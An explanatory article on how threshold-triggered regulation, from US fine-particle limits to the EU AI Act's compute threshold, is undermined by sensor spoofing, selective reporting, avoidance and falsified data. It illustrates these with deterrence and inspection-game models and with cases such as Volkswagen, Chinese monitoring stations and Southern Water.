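# Sensor Integrity and Falsified Data in Threshold-Triggered AI Governance

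## What is threshold-triggered governance, and what data does it run on?

In threshold-triggered governance, an official action follows when a measured number crosses a set threshold. Air pollution law in many countries works this way, as do parts of epidemic control. More recently, legislators have applied the approach to artificial intelligence, basing thresholds on the amount of computing used to train a model. This makes regulation predictable, because everyone can see the threshold in advance. However, the action depends on a measurement that the people facing the consequences often help produce.

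The US limit on fine particles is one example. Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across and can lodge deep in the lungs. In February 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered the limit on their annual mean concentration, averaged over three years, from 12.0 to 9.0 micrograms per cubic metre of air. After such a change, the EPA has two years to label every area of the country "attainment", "nonattainment" or "unclassifiable". A nonattainment area fails the standard or contributes to a nearby area's failure.

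Once an area is labeled nonattainment, the state has 18 months to adopt a plan for it and ordinarily has until the end of the sixth calendar year to meet the limit, according to EPA's *Implementing the Final Rule to Strengthen the National Air Quality Health Standard* (2024). Large new plants must offset their emissions with cuts elsewhere, and existing ones must adopt reasonably available controls. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) cites an estimate that nonattainment costs US manufacturers about $20 billion in revenue a year.

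This is a trigger rule, meaning that a set action follows when a monitored quantity crosses a stated threshold. Here the quantity is the three-year mean concentration, the threshold is 9.0 micrograms, and the action is the nonattainment label with its duties. Congress wrote the law to protect health, but no instrument can measure the harm that air does to a county's residents, so the regulator uses the concentration at particular monitoring sites as a proxy for that harm. Between 2001 and 2013, the years Zou studied, the particle network covered just over 600 counties with about 70% of the population. The other counties had no local reading to compare with the threshold.

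Exceeding a threshold does not automatically trigger every penalty. McCarthy (1997), in *Highway Fund Sanctions for Clean Air Act Violations*, pointed out that states can lose federal highway money for failing to submit or carry out a required plan, not for breaching the air quality standard, though accounts of the Act often describe this loss as the penalty for dirty air. Between 1990 and 1997, EPA started the sanctions clock 855 times but imposed sanctions in only 14 cases and withheld highway funds in only two.

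A threshold rule still depends on someone to act on it, and even the labelling can stall. In *Alliance of Nurses for Healthy Environments v. Zeldin* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in July 2026 that EPA had not yet labelled any area under the new limit, more than two years after adopting it. The court gave EPA until 6 February 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). An appeals court had upheld the limit itself in June, and in August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, other business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to review that decision.

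### From the air to the decision

A reading passes through five stages: the world, the sensor, transmission and storage, processing, and the decision. Scholars of regulation sometimes use a coarser scheme. For example, a London School of Economics (LSE) paper divides regulatory control systems into "detectors" that gather information, "directors" that set standards and "effectors" that change behaviour. The five stages mostly subdivide the detector, because different people control its parts.

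The world, here, is the air. Factories, traffic and wildfires fill it with particles, and the regulator controls none of them directly.

The monitored party is already involved at the sensor stage. State, local and tribal agencies own and operate most of the thousands of sites in the national air monitoring network, nearly 1,500 of which measure fine particles, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The older method draws air through a filter, which staff collect for laboratory analysis. Newer instruments run continuously and infer the concentration, for instance with a laser. With either method, the state's own agencies usually run the instruments, and the state must write a clean-up plan if the measured concentration is too high.

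The same agencies send the readings to EPA's database, the Air Quality System, and by 1 May each year they must attest that the previous year's data are complete and accurate. EPA's training slides, *Ambient Air Monitoring Data Certifications* (2026), state that EPA "does not 'validate' or 'certify'" what an agency submits. EPA reviews the data and attaches flags. One flag marks values that changed after certification, which the agency must then certify again. EPA treats uncertified data as questionable and might not use them.

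Processing turns hourly or daily values into the number that the rule compares with the threshold. For fine particles, this mostly means averaging, plus choosing which corrections to apply and which days to leave out. EPA makes the final decision on both choices. In other domains, an AI model does much of the processing, for example by identifying methane leaks in satellite images.

EPA also makes the decision, but the governor first recommends a label for each area, within a year of the new standard. EPA can depart from the recommendation if it gives the state 120 days' notice. The decision rests largely on three years of monitoring data, but EPA's *Learn About Particle Pollution Designations* also lists emissions, weather, terrain and administrative boundaries among the factors for drawing an area's borders. So the states run the second and third stages and make recommendations in the fifth,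 while EPA relies largely on measurements from instruments it doesn't own.

### Three kinds of falsification

Sensor spoofing means making an instrument, or the signal it sends, misrepresent the true state of the world. The survey *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) similarly describes sensor attacks as physical or cyber manipulation of sensor signals. A physical attack does not have to touch the electronics. If the air at an air monitor's inlet differs from the air in the neighbourhood, even a perfectly calibrated monitor will report a false number for the neighbourhood. Spoofing happens at the sensor stage, and also at the transmission stage when someone alters the signal on its way to the database.

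Data poisoning is an attack on processing, and it requires a model that learns. The attacker corrupts the data from which the model learns, so that its later judgements are wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an adversary who controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies examples there. NIST separates this from evasion, in which the adversary alters the input to a finished model. Evasion spoils the judgement on the altered input, but a poisoned model can go on misjudging accurate readings long after the interference has stopped, and a regulator would not discover this by checking the current sensors.

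Selective reporting means choosing what, when or where to measure or disclose so that true readings give a false picture. It is harder to identify because each reading can be true. It can occur at the sensor stage, when someone chooses where to place a monitor, or at the transmission stage, when someone chooses which results to send on. Zou cites work by Grainger, Schreiber and Chang, who used satellite data to examine whether state governments place air monitors strategically.

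A party can exclude data without reporting selectively. For example, EPA's Exceptional Events Rule lets a state ask the agency to disregard readings raised by wildfire smoke. The state may well have self-interested reasons to ask, since those readings can put an area over the limit, but it has to file a demonstration, and EPA decides whether to accept it. Outsiders know about the exclusion, so they can argue about whether the rule is too generous.

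### What falsification is not

The clearest case of honest error in this network involves a continuous monitor, the Teledyne T640. States began using it in 2017 and had about 400 units reporting by 2023. EPA (2024) acknowledged that it read about 20% higher than filter-based reference samplers beside it, and that the gap widened in smoke. With a 20% error, an area with a true mean of 8 micrograms would have measured about 9.6 and failed the limit of 9.0.

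Nothing suggests bad faith. The bias worked against the states that operated the monitors, and those states reported it from early on. The manufacturer derived a correction from sites where both kinds of instrument ran side by side, and in 2024 EPA applied it to the hourly fine-particle data back to 2017.

EPA revised seven years of stored pollution data downward just after tightening the limit, which sounds alarming out of context. The revision counts as a correction because EPA published its reasons, kept the original values in the public database and let states apply to opt out for particular monitors. The matter remains open, and in March 2026 the Association of Air Pollution Control Agencies complained that it had heard of no further work on the instrument's trouble with smoke (AAPCA, 2026).

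The T640 also shows that a monitor that is 20% off because of a design flaw can produce the same readings as one that is 20% off because of tampering. The reference samplers exposed the flaw, as did an audit programme that takes portable samplers to a selection of sites each year. An independent channel is a second source of data on the same quantity, outside the monitored party's control. The audit programme only partly qualifies, because EPA runs it together with the states.

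Avoidance means changing real behaviour, but only enough to stay out of the monitor's view or under the threshold. Zou's study is the best evidence of it in air monitoring. Because filter sampling is labour-intensive, EPA let many sites measure only one day in six, on dates it published in advance. Zou compared 13 years of satellite measurements of airborne particles around those sites and found that levels were 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days.

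The average gap is small, about the size of the difference between weekdays and weekends, but it exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the limit and was almost zero when the same county's air had been good. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six monitor stopped operating, a pattern that weather would not produce.

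Who was responsible is less certain. Cities were 10% more likely to issue public air quality warnings on monitored days, which points to some coordination by local government. Large gaps were also more common where wood-products manufacturers clustered, and that industry often runs below full capacity, so it has room to adjust. This evidence is circumstantial because the satellite passes over only once a day, in mid-morning, and cannot identify a factory that cut back.

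The gap that Zou found does not require anyone to have falsified data. The air on monitored days really was cleaner, and the instruments recorded it correctly. For residents, the outcome is the same as with selective reporting: an annual mean that makes the county's air look cleaner than it was. But in selective reporting the monitored party picks the sample, while here EPA picked it and behaviour shifted around it. Measuring every day would therefore address the gap, but tamper-proof monitors would not. EPA figures from 1993 put the cost of daily measurement at about $41,000 per site per year, against $21,000 for one day in six.

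### Two meanings of "AI governance"

In this field, "AI governance" can mean either governing AI or using AI to govern. Ulbricht and Yeung make this distinction in *Algorithmic regulation* when they write of regulation "of and through algorithms".

In the first sense, AI is the thing being governed. The monitored quantity is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Like particle concentration, compute is a proxy, in this case for the model's capabilities and the harm it might cause. The five stages look quite different, though, because the developer trains the model, keeps the hardware records and calculates the total, and so can control every stage up to the decision. Stopping training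 just below the threshold is avoidance, whereas exceeding it and reporting a lower figure is falsification.

In the second sense, AI does the monitoring, or even the enforcement. The UN Environment Programme runs a methane alert system that draws on more than 30 satellite instruments and uses AI models to separate leaks from background noise. AI-assisted work picked out 80–85% of confirmed detections before an expert looked at them, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), and analysts can now get through 12 to 15 times more data. Analysts still check every detection the AI flags before a notice goes to a government or company, so AI is used in the processing stage and people make the decision.

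China's environment ministry has gone further in replacing visits with remote checks. It carried out 204,000 off-site inspections in 2025 while on-site checks fell by nearly 40%, and the rate at which authorities found problems rose by 10 to 25 percentage points, according to Caixin Global's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026). The ministry credits satellites, AI and big data. But inspectors will find more problems per visit when they go where a satellite has already spotted something, and the higher rate doesn't measure how many problems the remote systems miss.

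The table compares the three main domains. In epidemics the threshold can be as low as one case. Under the International Health Regulations, the agreement behind international disease alerts, a country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even a single case of smallpox.

| Domain | Monitored quantity | Who measures it | What crossing the line sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Pollutant concentration in the air, or tonnes of methane per hour from a site | For US air, mostly state, local and tribal agencies; for methane, companies and satellite operators | For US air, a nonattainment label, a state plan and stricter permits; for large methane leaks, a notice to the government and company |
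| Epidemics | Number of cases of a disease | Clinics and laboratories, reporting through national health authorities | Notification to WHO; possibly public health measures and travel restrictions |
| Compute | Training compute, in FLOP | The AI developer | Under the EU's AI Act, a presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce risks |

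## Why do thresholds tempt people to falsify data?

A company whose emissions are just over a limit can cut them, accept the consequences or misreport the number. Misreporting saves the company money if the expected penalty is smaller than the cost of being honest.

Suppose crossing the threshold costs the company G. If it falsifies its data, the regulator catches it with probability p, and it then loses a total of F, including the G it was trying to avoid. Honesty costs G for certain and falsification costs pF on average, so a company that cares only about money has no reason to falsify when pF is at least G. The economist Gary Becker applied this kind of reasoning to crime in general in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats obedience to the law as something society has to pay for.

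If G is $10 million and F is $25 million, p must be at least 0.4. A regulator that catches only one falsifier in ten would need an F of $100 million. Raising the penalty looks much cheaper than quadrupling the chance of detection, but penalties can only go so high.

Bankruptcy limits the penalty, because a company with $15 million in assets can't lose $25 million. For that company, p would have to be 0.67. Judges may also be reluctant to impose a penalty far out of proportion to the harm, or may demand stronger proof first, which lowers p.

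Regulators can also accuse honest companies by mistake. If they wrongly accuse 5% of them, a company that was never over the line expects to lose $5 million when F is $100 million. These mistakes also weaken deterrence, because honest companies can be penalized too. With F at $25 million and the same 5% error rate, a company over the line expects to lose $10.75 million by reporting honestly, and the p needed to deter it from falsifying data rises from 0.40 to 0.43.

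Detection also costs money, so Becker concluded that society should tolerate some offending. The Encyclopedia of Law and Economics summarises his argument as saying that the best policy minimises the combined cost of crime and of fighting it.

Not everyone calculates like this. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in English health care, Bevan and Hood (2006) distinguished four types of people: "saints", who report their own failures; "honest triers", who neither advertise failures nor falsify the data; "reactive gamers", who share the regulator's goals but cheat if they have a reason and an opportunity; and "rational maniacs", who want to hide what they are doing. St George's hospital trust was a saint because it twice drew attention to poor results in its own heart and lung transplant programme, and suspended the work itself. The deterrence condition matters mainly for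 the gamers, but Bevan and Hood warned that the number of gamers can grow as honest managers learn that not cheating puts them at a disadvantage.

### Why the temptation is greatest near the line

The calculation so far used the same p for every lie, but a big lie is usually easier to catch than a small one. Suppose the limit is 100 units and the chance of detection rises by two percentage points for every unit a company conceals. A company emitting 110 units has to conceal 10, which saves it $10 million and carries an expected penalty of $5 million. A company emitting 130 has to conceal 30 to save the same $10 million, but its expected penalty is $15 million, so it does better to report honestly. With these numbers, falsification pays only for companies emitting between 100 and 120 units.

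Thresholds tempt people to falsify data because a company one unit over the limit faces the same consequences as one 50 units over. The companies closest to the limit can therefore avoid all of those consequences with the smallest lie.

If every company in that range falsified, the reports would show a cluster just below 100 and almost nothing between 100 and 120. Economists call such a cluster bunching. It can be a sign of falsification, but real behaviour produces it too. Bevan and Hood described how slow hospitals speed up to meet a waiting-time target, while fast ones have a reason to let their times slip towards it. An AI developer that stops training just short of 10²⁵ FLOP would also add to a cluster without misreporting anything. Statistical tests can show that a cluster is too sharp to be due to chance, but explaining it takes other evidence.

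### Rules that allow for falsification

One remedy is to remove the step. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, studied contracts between a party with a steady income, such as an insurer, and a party with an uncertain income that it can misstate at a cost, such as a farmer. The farmer pays more after a good harvest, and so has a reason to hide part of it. For a broad class of falsification costs, the best contract that leaves no reason to lie sets the same payment for all poor harvests. Above that range, the payment rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of harvest. A small lie therefore never saves a large sum, whereas at a threshold it can. Graded penalties apply the same idea to regulation.

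Another remedy is to keep the step but move it. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) models a regulator that wants to approve only compliant products and a manufacturer that wants approval regardless and can secretly falsify the test's inputs. Its example is vehicle emissions. Falsifying costs the manufacturer more the further it moves the result from the truth.

Suppose the legal limit is again 100, and each unit of falsification costs the manufacturer one-twentieth of what approval is worth. The regulator can then set the working standard at 80. If a car truly emits more than 100, its maker would have to falsify the result by more than 20 units to pass, which costs more than approval is worth, so the maker doesn't try. If a car emits 90, it is legal but misses the working standard, and its maker falsifies by 10 units to pass. The regulator therefore approves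 every legal car and rejects every illegal one, although many of the test results are false. Perez-Richet and Skreta called this "productive falsification" and proved that, in their model, the best test must induce some falsification.

When falsification is cheaper, even the strictest possible standard may leave it worthwhile to cheat for a car slightly over the limit. The best the regulator can do is approve some of these illegal cars at random. If cheating would cost 70% of the value of approval, for instance, a 30% chance of passing honestly is just enough to make cheating pointless. If falsification is cheaper still, the regulator must also reject some legal cars. When falsification is free, the test provides no useful information unless the regulator can detect the falsification.

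A real regulator would struggle to use this design, because it would have to know what cheating costs and announce publicly that it will approve a share of cars that break the law. But the conclusion about free falsification holds whether or not anyone adopts the design. A regulator can learn very little from a monitored quantity that can be changed by editing a spreadsheet, unless someone checks it.

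### Why inspection leaves some cheating

Checking costs money, and the regulator decides how much to do. The theory of inspection games models this as a contest between an inspector and an inspected party, each anticipating the other. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), traces the theory to arms-control analysis in the 1960s and describes its extension to accounting and environmental surveillance, including cases where the inspected party manipulates the data.

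Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, worked through a simple case, ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If inspectors check everyone, everyone pays and the checks bring in no fines. If the operator therefore stops checking, passengers stop paying, and checks become worthwhile again. No fixed choice is stable. In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, both sides act at random:

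- The operator checks a passenger with probability fare ÷ fine, which makes paying and dodging equally expensive on average.
- Passengers dodge with probability cost of a check ÷ fine, so that fines exactly pay for the checks.

In the emissions example, G corresponds to the fare and F to the fine, so the regulator inspects with probability 10 ÷ 25, the same 0.4 as before. If an inspection costs $1 million and always detects falsification, and the regulator keeps all of F, then 4% of companies falsify. The rate doesn't fall to zero because, if nobody falsified, the regulator would have no reason to pay for inspections, and without inspections companies would profit from falsifying.

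Doubling G makes the regulator inspect twice as often, but falsification stays at 4%. Halving the cost of an inspection cuts falsification to 2% without changing the inspection rate.

Munich only partly matched the model. Avenhaus found that the fare and fine roughly fitted the predicted checking rate, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors were bringing in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggested this was partly because the checks weren't really random. Habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets.

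A regulator can do better than this equilibrium if it publicly commits to a rate of inspection and sticks to it even when inspections find nothing. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of visits and an inspected party that can count them. Suppose the inspector has one visit to use over two periods, the inspected party plans a single violation, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from getting away with it. The inspector should visit in the first period with probability one-third, and otherwise in the second. Tossing a coin would be worse because it makes an early visit more likely, and after an early visit the inspected party knows that the second period is safe. If the inspector commits to these odds, the inspected party obeys the rules until the last visit has been used, after which it can break them without being caught.

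The regulator should publish the odds of a measurement but keep the dates secret. EPA announced in advance which one day in six it would measure, and Zou found dirtier air on the other days. Bevan and Hood compared a good monitoring scheme to a lottery, whose workings everyone can examine without learning which numbers will come up.

Real inspections also raise false alarms. In Avenhaus's arms-control version, the inspector always checks and announces how sensitive the test will be. A more sensitive test catches more violations but wrongly flags more honest states. The inspector does best with the lowest false positive rate at which the state no longer gains from a violation. The state then complies, so every alarm is false. The inspectorate may therefore look useless even though it is the reason the state complies.

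### What Goodhart's law claims

The economist Charles Goodhart claimed that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). People often cite Goodhart's law for the broader claim that any measure becomes useless once someone turns it into a target. Bevan and Hood trace the law to Britain's failed attempt to control inflation through targets for the money supply.

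A statistical regularity can be genuine at first. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that it depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and that using it for control changes those institutions. Under Goodhart's law, such regularities only "tend to" collapse, so some measures may hold up.

A metric can also fail under pressure without anyone lying. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways a metric can fail, and two matter most for a trigger rule. People can falsify the number, or they can put real effort into improving it without improving what it stands for. One English hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. Bevan and Hood reported that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The hospital had shortened the wait for new patients, so an audit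 of those waiting times would have found nothing wrong.

### The eight-minute ambulance target

England's ambulance services show both kinds of failure, alongside real improvement. From 1996, their target was to reach 75% of "category A" calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The target was set for medical reasons. A Scottish study of cardiac arrests found that 6% of patients reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital, and estimated that arriving within eight or five minutes would raise this to between 8% and 10%.

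For years the target had little force, and in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40%. In 2002 the government included it in published "star ratings" of health organisations. A service below 65% got zero stars, and its chief executive might lose their job. By the end of 2002–03 the worst service was close to 70%. The number of services meeting the target rose from 3 in 2000–01 to 26 of 31 in 2004–05, according to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009).

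Some of the improvement was false. In an ordinary service, the number of calls falls off gradually as response times get longer. The health inspectorate found bunching in some services, with a spike at eight minutes and a shortage just after it. In about a third of services, staff had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. One service had spikes at every whole minute, but Bevan and Hamblin put this down to staff rounding times by hand.

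Bevan and Hamblin concluded that the ratings produced substantial real improvement, because the inspectorate estimated that corrections added at most 6% to a service's performance, whereas services had improved by up to 20%. Results in Wales and Scotland support this conclusion. Wales had the same target, and Scotland adopted it later, but neither had star ratings, and both averaged below 60%.

The 6% covers only altered times. Services also decided which calls counted as category A, and the share ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to help meet the target, but the inspectorate found hard evidence of this only once. Services also started the clock at different points. So the size of the true improvement remains uncertain, and its effect on survival is even less certain.

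Some of the effort to meet the target was also useless. The first vehicle to arrive stopped the clock, even if it was a motorbike and the patient needed to go to hospital. One in four patients who needed hospital treatment then waited longer, and the target didn't count that extra wait, according to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*. Some services also allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls in time.

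The ratings sharply raised G in the deterrence condition but did little to raise p. Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit of the data, much of which came from the organisations being rated. Inspectors had identified the Wiltshire service as one of the worst offenders, but its control room staff altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years later. A national audit in 2006 found inaccurate recording at 6 of the 31 services. Bevan and Hamblin argued that a rating system with real consequences needs measures against gaming from the start. They did not favour removing the pressure, because services would probably ignore a target that gave them no reason to cheat.

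### When people want to cross the line

Some rules reward the party that crosses the threshold, for example by releasing aid once losses or case numbers are high enough. The deterrence condition still applies, but G is now the benefit of crossing, and the reported values bunch just past the threshold instead of just short of it.

The farmer who hides part of the harvest has this kind of incentive, because he benefits from looking poorer. Some British health bodies had it too. Official reviews that Bevan and Hamblin cite described a perception that Wales "rewarded failure" on waiting times and that Scotland bailed out failing health boards with extra cash. This is evidence of an incentive, not of falsified figures. Soviet planners based next year's target on this year's output, so factory managers had a similar reason to hide how much they could produce. According to one saying, a wise director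 fulfils the plan by 105% but never by 125%.

Outsiders can also cause a false trigger. A company might want a regulator to shut down a competitor's plant, or a government might want inspectors sent to a rival country. Perez-Richet and Skreta mention a harmless example in which the artist Simon Weckert created a fake traffic jam on Google Maps by walking a cart full of mobile phones along a Berlin street. The map's data came from phones, and people who lived or drove on that street couldn't control what Weckert's phones sent.

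Penalties work poorly against this kind of interference because the regulator may not know whom to punish. Holding the monitored party responsible for every alarming reading would punish the victim. The regulator can instead wait for an independent channel to confirm the reading before acting, but this delays the response to real events and gives a party that has crossed the threshold another measurement to dispute. How much confirmation to require depends on which mistake is worse. A mistaken methane notice might lead to an unnecessary site visit, while waiting too long to confirm a case of smallpox lets the disease spread.

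## How have pollution monitors on the ground been falsified?

Some people have made pollution monitors give false readings. Others have left the monitors alone but influenced when they measured or how clean the air was at the time. Court and regulator records describe the false readings in detail because producing them is usually illegal. Evidence of the other methods comes mainly from statistical studies of the US air monitoring network.

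### Volkswagen's test software

US regulators tested new cars in a laboratory by running them through a published sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers. In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. They concluded that they could not meet the limits and still attract enough buyers, so they decided to cheat the test, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

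About 590,000 Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche cars sold in the United States had software that recognised the published test sequence, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road. In normal driving, cars with the smaller engine emitted up to 40 times the limit, and those with the larger engine up to nine times.

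This was a failure at the sensor stage, although the laboratory's instruments measured the exhaust accurately. The same car produced very different exhaust on the road, so more careful calibration would not have helped. Regulators had a good reason to publish the test sequence, since it lets them compare cars, but publishing it also allowed the software to recognise the test.

The tests that exposed Volkswagen began as an attempt by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, to show European legislators that diesel cars could run with low nitrogen oxide emissions. US models were useful for this because they had to meet tougher limits, and the council was not investigating Volkswagen (CAFEE timeline, 2019). CAFEE, an engine research centre at West Virginia University, did the work under an award of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

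In spring 2013 the centre fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California. It also drove one of them nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the five routes and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars met the limit when tested on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory.

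Two details made this hard to explain innocently. The road tests started with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones, so the road results should have been lower. The third car emitted about ten times the limit on steep rural roads but stayed at or below it everywhere else, which showed that a diesel car could meet the limit in ordinary traffic.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of fraud. They identified the cars by letter and warned that their conclusions applied only to those three vehicles. They also suggested a technical reason why one car's emissions rose by 19% to 90% while its particle filter was cleaning itself, but that increase is far smaller than a factor of 15. The university later confirmed in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that the two high-emitting cars were Volkswagens.

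The road tests showed that something was wrong, but regulators took more than a year to find out what. California's regulator, working with EPA, tested cars itself and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For over 18 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, employees answered with test results and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical problems. In the same period the company issued a software update that it said would improve durability and emissions, but that made the software better at recognising a test.

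Volkswagen engineers admitted the cheating to California's regulator on 3 September 2015, and EPA issued a formal notice of violation 15 days later. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. With earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, the total came to $20 billion, or about $34,000 per car.

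In the deterrence condition, F was enormous but didn't deter Volkswagen, probably because p looked small. The software went undetected through seven model years, and EPA didn't announce that it would start screening for such devices until a week after issuing its notice. The 2017 settlement also requires the company to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that revealed the cheating.

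German courts have been slower. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former executives of fraud after a trial that lasted almost four years, according to Connor's *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (2025). The former head of diesel development was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, the head of drive-train electronics to two years and seven months, and the other two received suspended sentences, according to Euronews' *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* (2025). A fifth criminal trial, with six defendants, opened there in November 2026, more than eleven years after the cheating came to light, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026).

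### Chinese air stations, steel mills and laboratories

In several Chinese cases, public officials falsified the data. The central government judges cities partly by their air quality, so low pollution readings help the local officials responsible for it.

In the leading case, local environmental officials in Xi'an blocked the air inlet of a national monitoring station in 2016. The national monitoring centre noticed during a routine data review that the station's readings were unusually low, and sent inspectors. A court convicted the officials of damaging a computer information system and sentenced them to less than two years in prison. It reasoned that the station was part of a system for collecting and processing data, and that blocking the inlet corrupted the system's data. China's Supreme People's Court later published the decision as a guiding case, which lower courts are supposed to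 consult.

A larger case followed in Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province. In 2018 a court sentenced 16 people, including the former head of the city's environment bureau, for interfering with six national stations more than 100 times in about a year.

Other officials interfered with readings less directly. In 2017 and 2018, people sprayed water near nine air stations, and the authorities punished the officials responsible. Water removes particles from the air, and cities do spray streets to keep dust down, which temporarily improves the air. But spraying only around a monitor cleans the air at its inlet and hardly anywhere else, so it counts as sensor spoofing even though the instrument is intact.

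In all these cases the failure was at the sensor stage, at stations meant to represent a whole district. In Tangshan, China's main steelmaking city, the problem was in records that the companies kept themselves. In March 2021 the environment minister led an unannounced inspection of steel mills there during a pollution alert. Inspectors found mills that had not made the required production cuts and had falsified their records to hide it. In 2022 Tangshan courts sentenced 47 steel company officials for falsifying pollution data.

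The inspectors could see whether a furnace was running and compare that with the log. If a mill falsifies its emissions data and production records to match, a reviewer who has only those two sources may find nothing wrong.

More recently, the environment ministry has published cases against third-party laboratories. Many Chinese companies choose and pay a private laboratory to sample their emissions and write the report that goes to the regulator, so the laboratory is not fully independent of the company it monitors. Some laboratories have issued reports with invented results. Since March 2021, China's criminal law has explicitly covered environmental monitoring staff who provide false documents, and a national monitoring regulation took effect in 2026.

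These prosecutions are not a measure of how common tampering has been, because they cover only the officials and companies that were caught, and the number of cases can rise simply because inspectors look harder. Reported pollution rose when China automated its stations, which is some evidence that tampering went well beyond the convictions.

### Southern Water's sewage samples

English water companies take many of the samples that show whether their own sewage works comply with their permits. Ofwat, the economic regulator for water in England and Wales, also used the results to decide what a company owed for poor performance. A company that reported a failed sample could therefore lose money.

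In 2019 Ofwat found that Southern Water, which serves parts of south-east England, had manipulated sampling and misreported the performance of its sewage works between 2010 and 2017. Staff knew when samples were due and arranged for no treated wastewater to leave the works then, so there was nothing to sample. Ofwat called this "artificial no-flows". The failure began at the sensor stage and continued into transmission, when the company sent regulators figures that overstated the works' performance.

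Works sometimes have no outflow for ordinary reasons, so a record that no water was flowing at a certain hour could be true. Nobody could tell from a single record whether staff had arranged it. Ofwat's investigators drew on the company's internal records, which showed what the staff had intended.

Southern Water agreed to a £126 million package, of which £3 million was a fine and £123 million was to be returned to customers through their bills. Part of the £123 million was money the company would have paid in performance penalties if it had reported honestly. Recovering that money removes the gain from misreporting but does not punish it, so it does little to deter a company that expects to avoid detection most of the time.

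The Environment Agency, which enforces pollution law in England, ran a separate criminal investigation into Southern Water, the largest in the agency's history. In 2019 a court convicted five of the company's employees of obstructing agency officers who were trying to collect records. In 2021 the company pleaded guilty to 51 offences, and Canterbury Crown Court fined it £90 million for 6,971 illegal sewage discharges between 2010 and 2015. This larger penalty was based on evidence that sewage had reached rivers and coastal waters, which is easier to explain to a court than misleading samples.

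### Cleaner air on monitored days

A polluted place can look clean even when no one falsifies samples. Zou showed this with US monitors that measured particles one day in six. The monitors had no readings for the other five days, so Zou used satellite data and found that pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones.

The satellite measures how strongly particles in the air weaken sunlight, with one value for each 10 by 10 km square. Each value covers the whole column of air from the ground up, so it differs from the concentration at an air inlet, but it is available for both monitored and unmonitored days. Almost nothing else that affects pollution repeats every six days. Factories and commuters follow a seven-day week, so over time the monitored day falls as often on Sundays as on Mondays.

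Zou's main comparison covered 1,193 sites in 563 counties. Average pollution was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the monitored sixth day. The drop exceeded 7% in counties whose fine-particle average the previous month was above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, then the annual limit.

Another check suggests that people were responding to the threshold. Zou found no gap around more than 800 monitors for hazardous air pollutants, most of which followed the same one-day-in-six calendar but had no legal limit to enforce. If the calendar itself had made the air cleaner, the gap should have appeared there too.

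The strongest evidence comes from the 490 sites that stopped monitoring, where the gap between monitored and unmonitored days had been about 2.1%. Zou compared these sites with others in the same state that stayed open and found that pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored and changed little on the rest. So polluters had been cutting back on the one day in six that was monitored, without polluting more on the other five to compensate.

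A gap of this size can decide whether a county passes. Suppose the limit is 15 micrograms and the concentration on unmonitored days is 15.5, which is 7% higher than on monitored days. The monitor then reports an average of about 14.5 and the county passes, although the true average is about 15.3. This example is close to a worst case, because the 7% gap appeared only after highly polluted months. The percentage change in the satellite's measure also may not equal the change at ground level.

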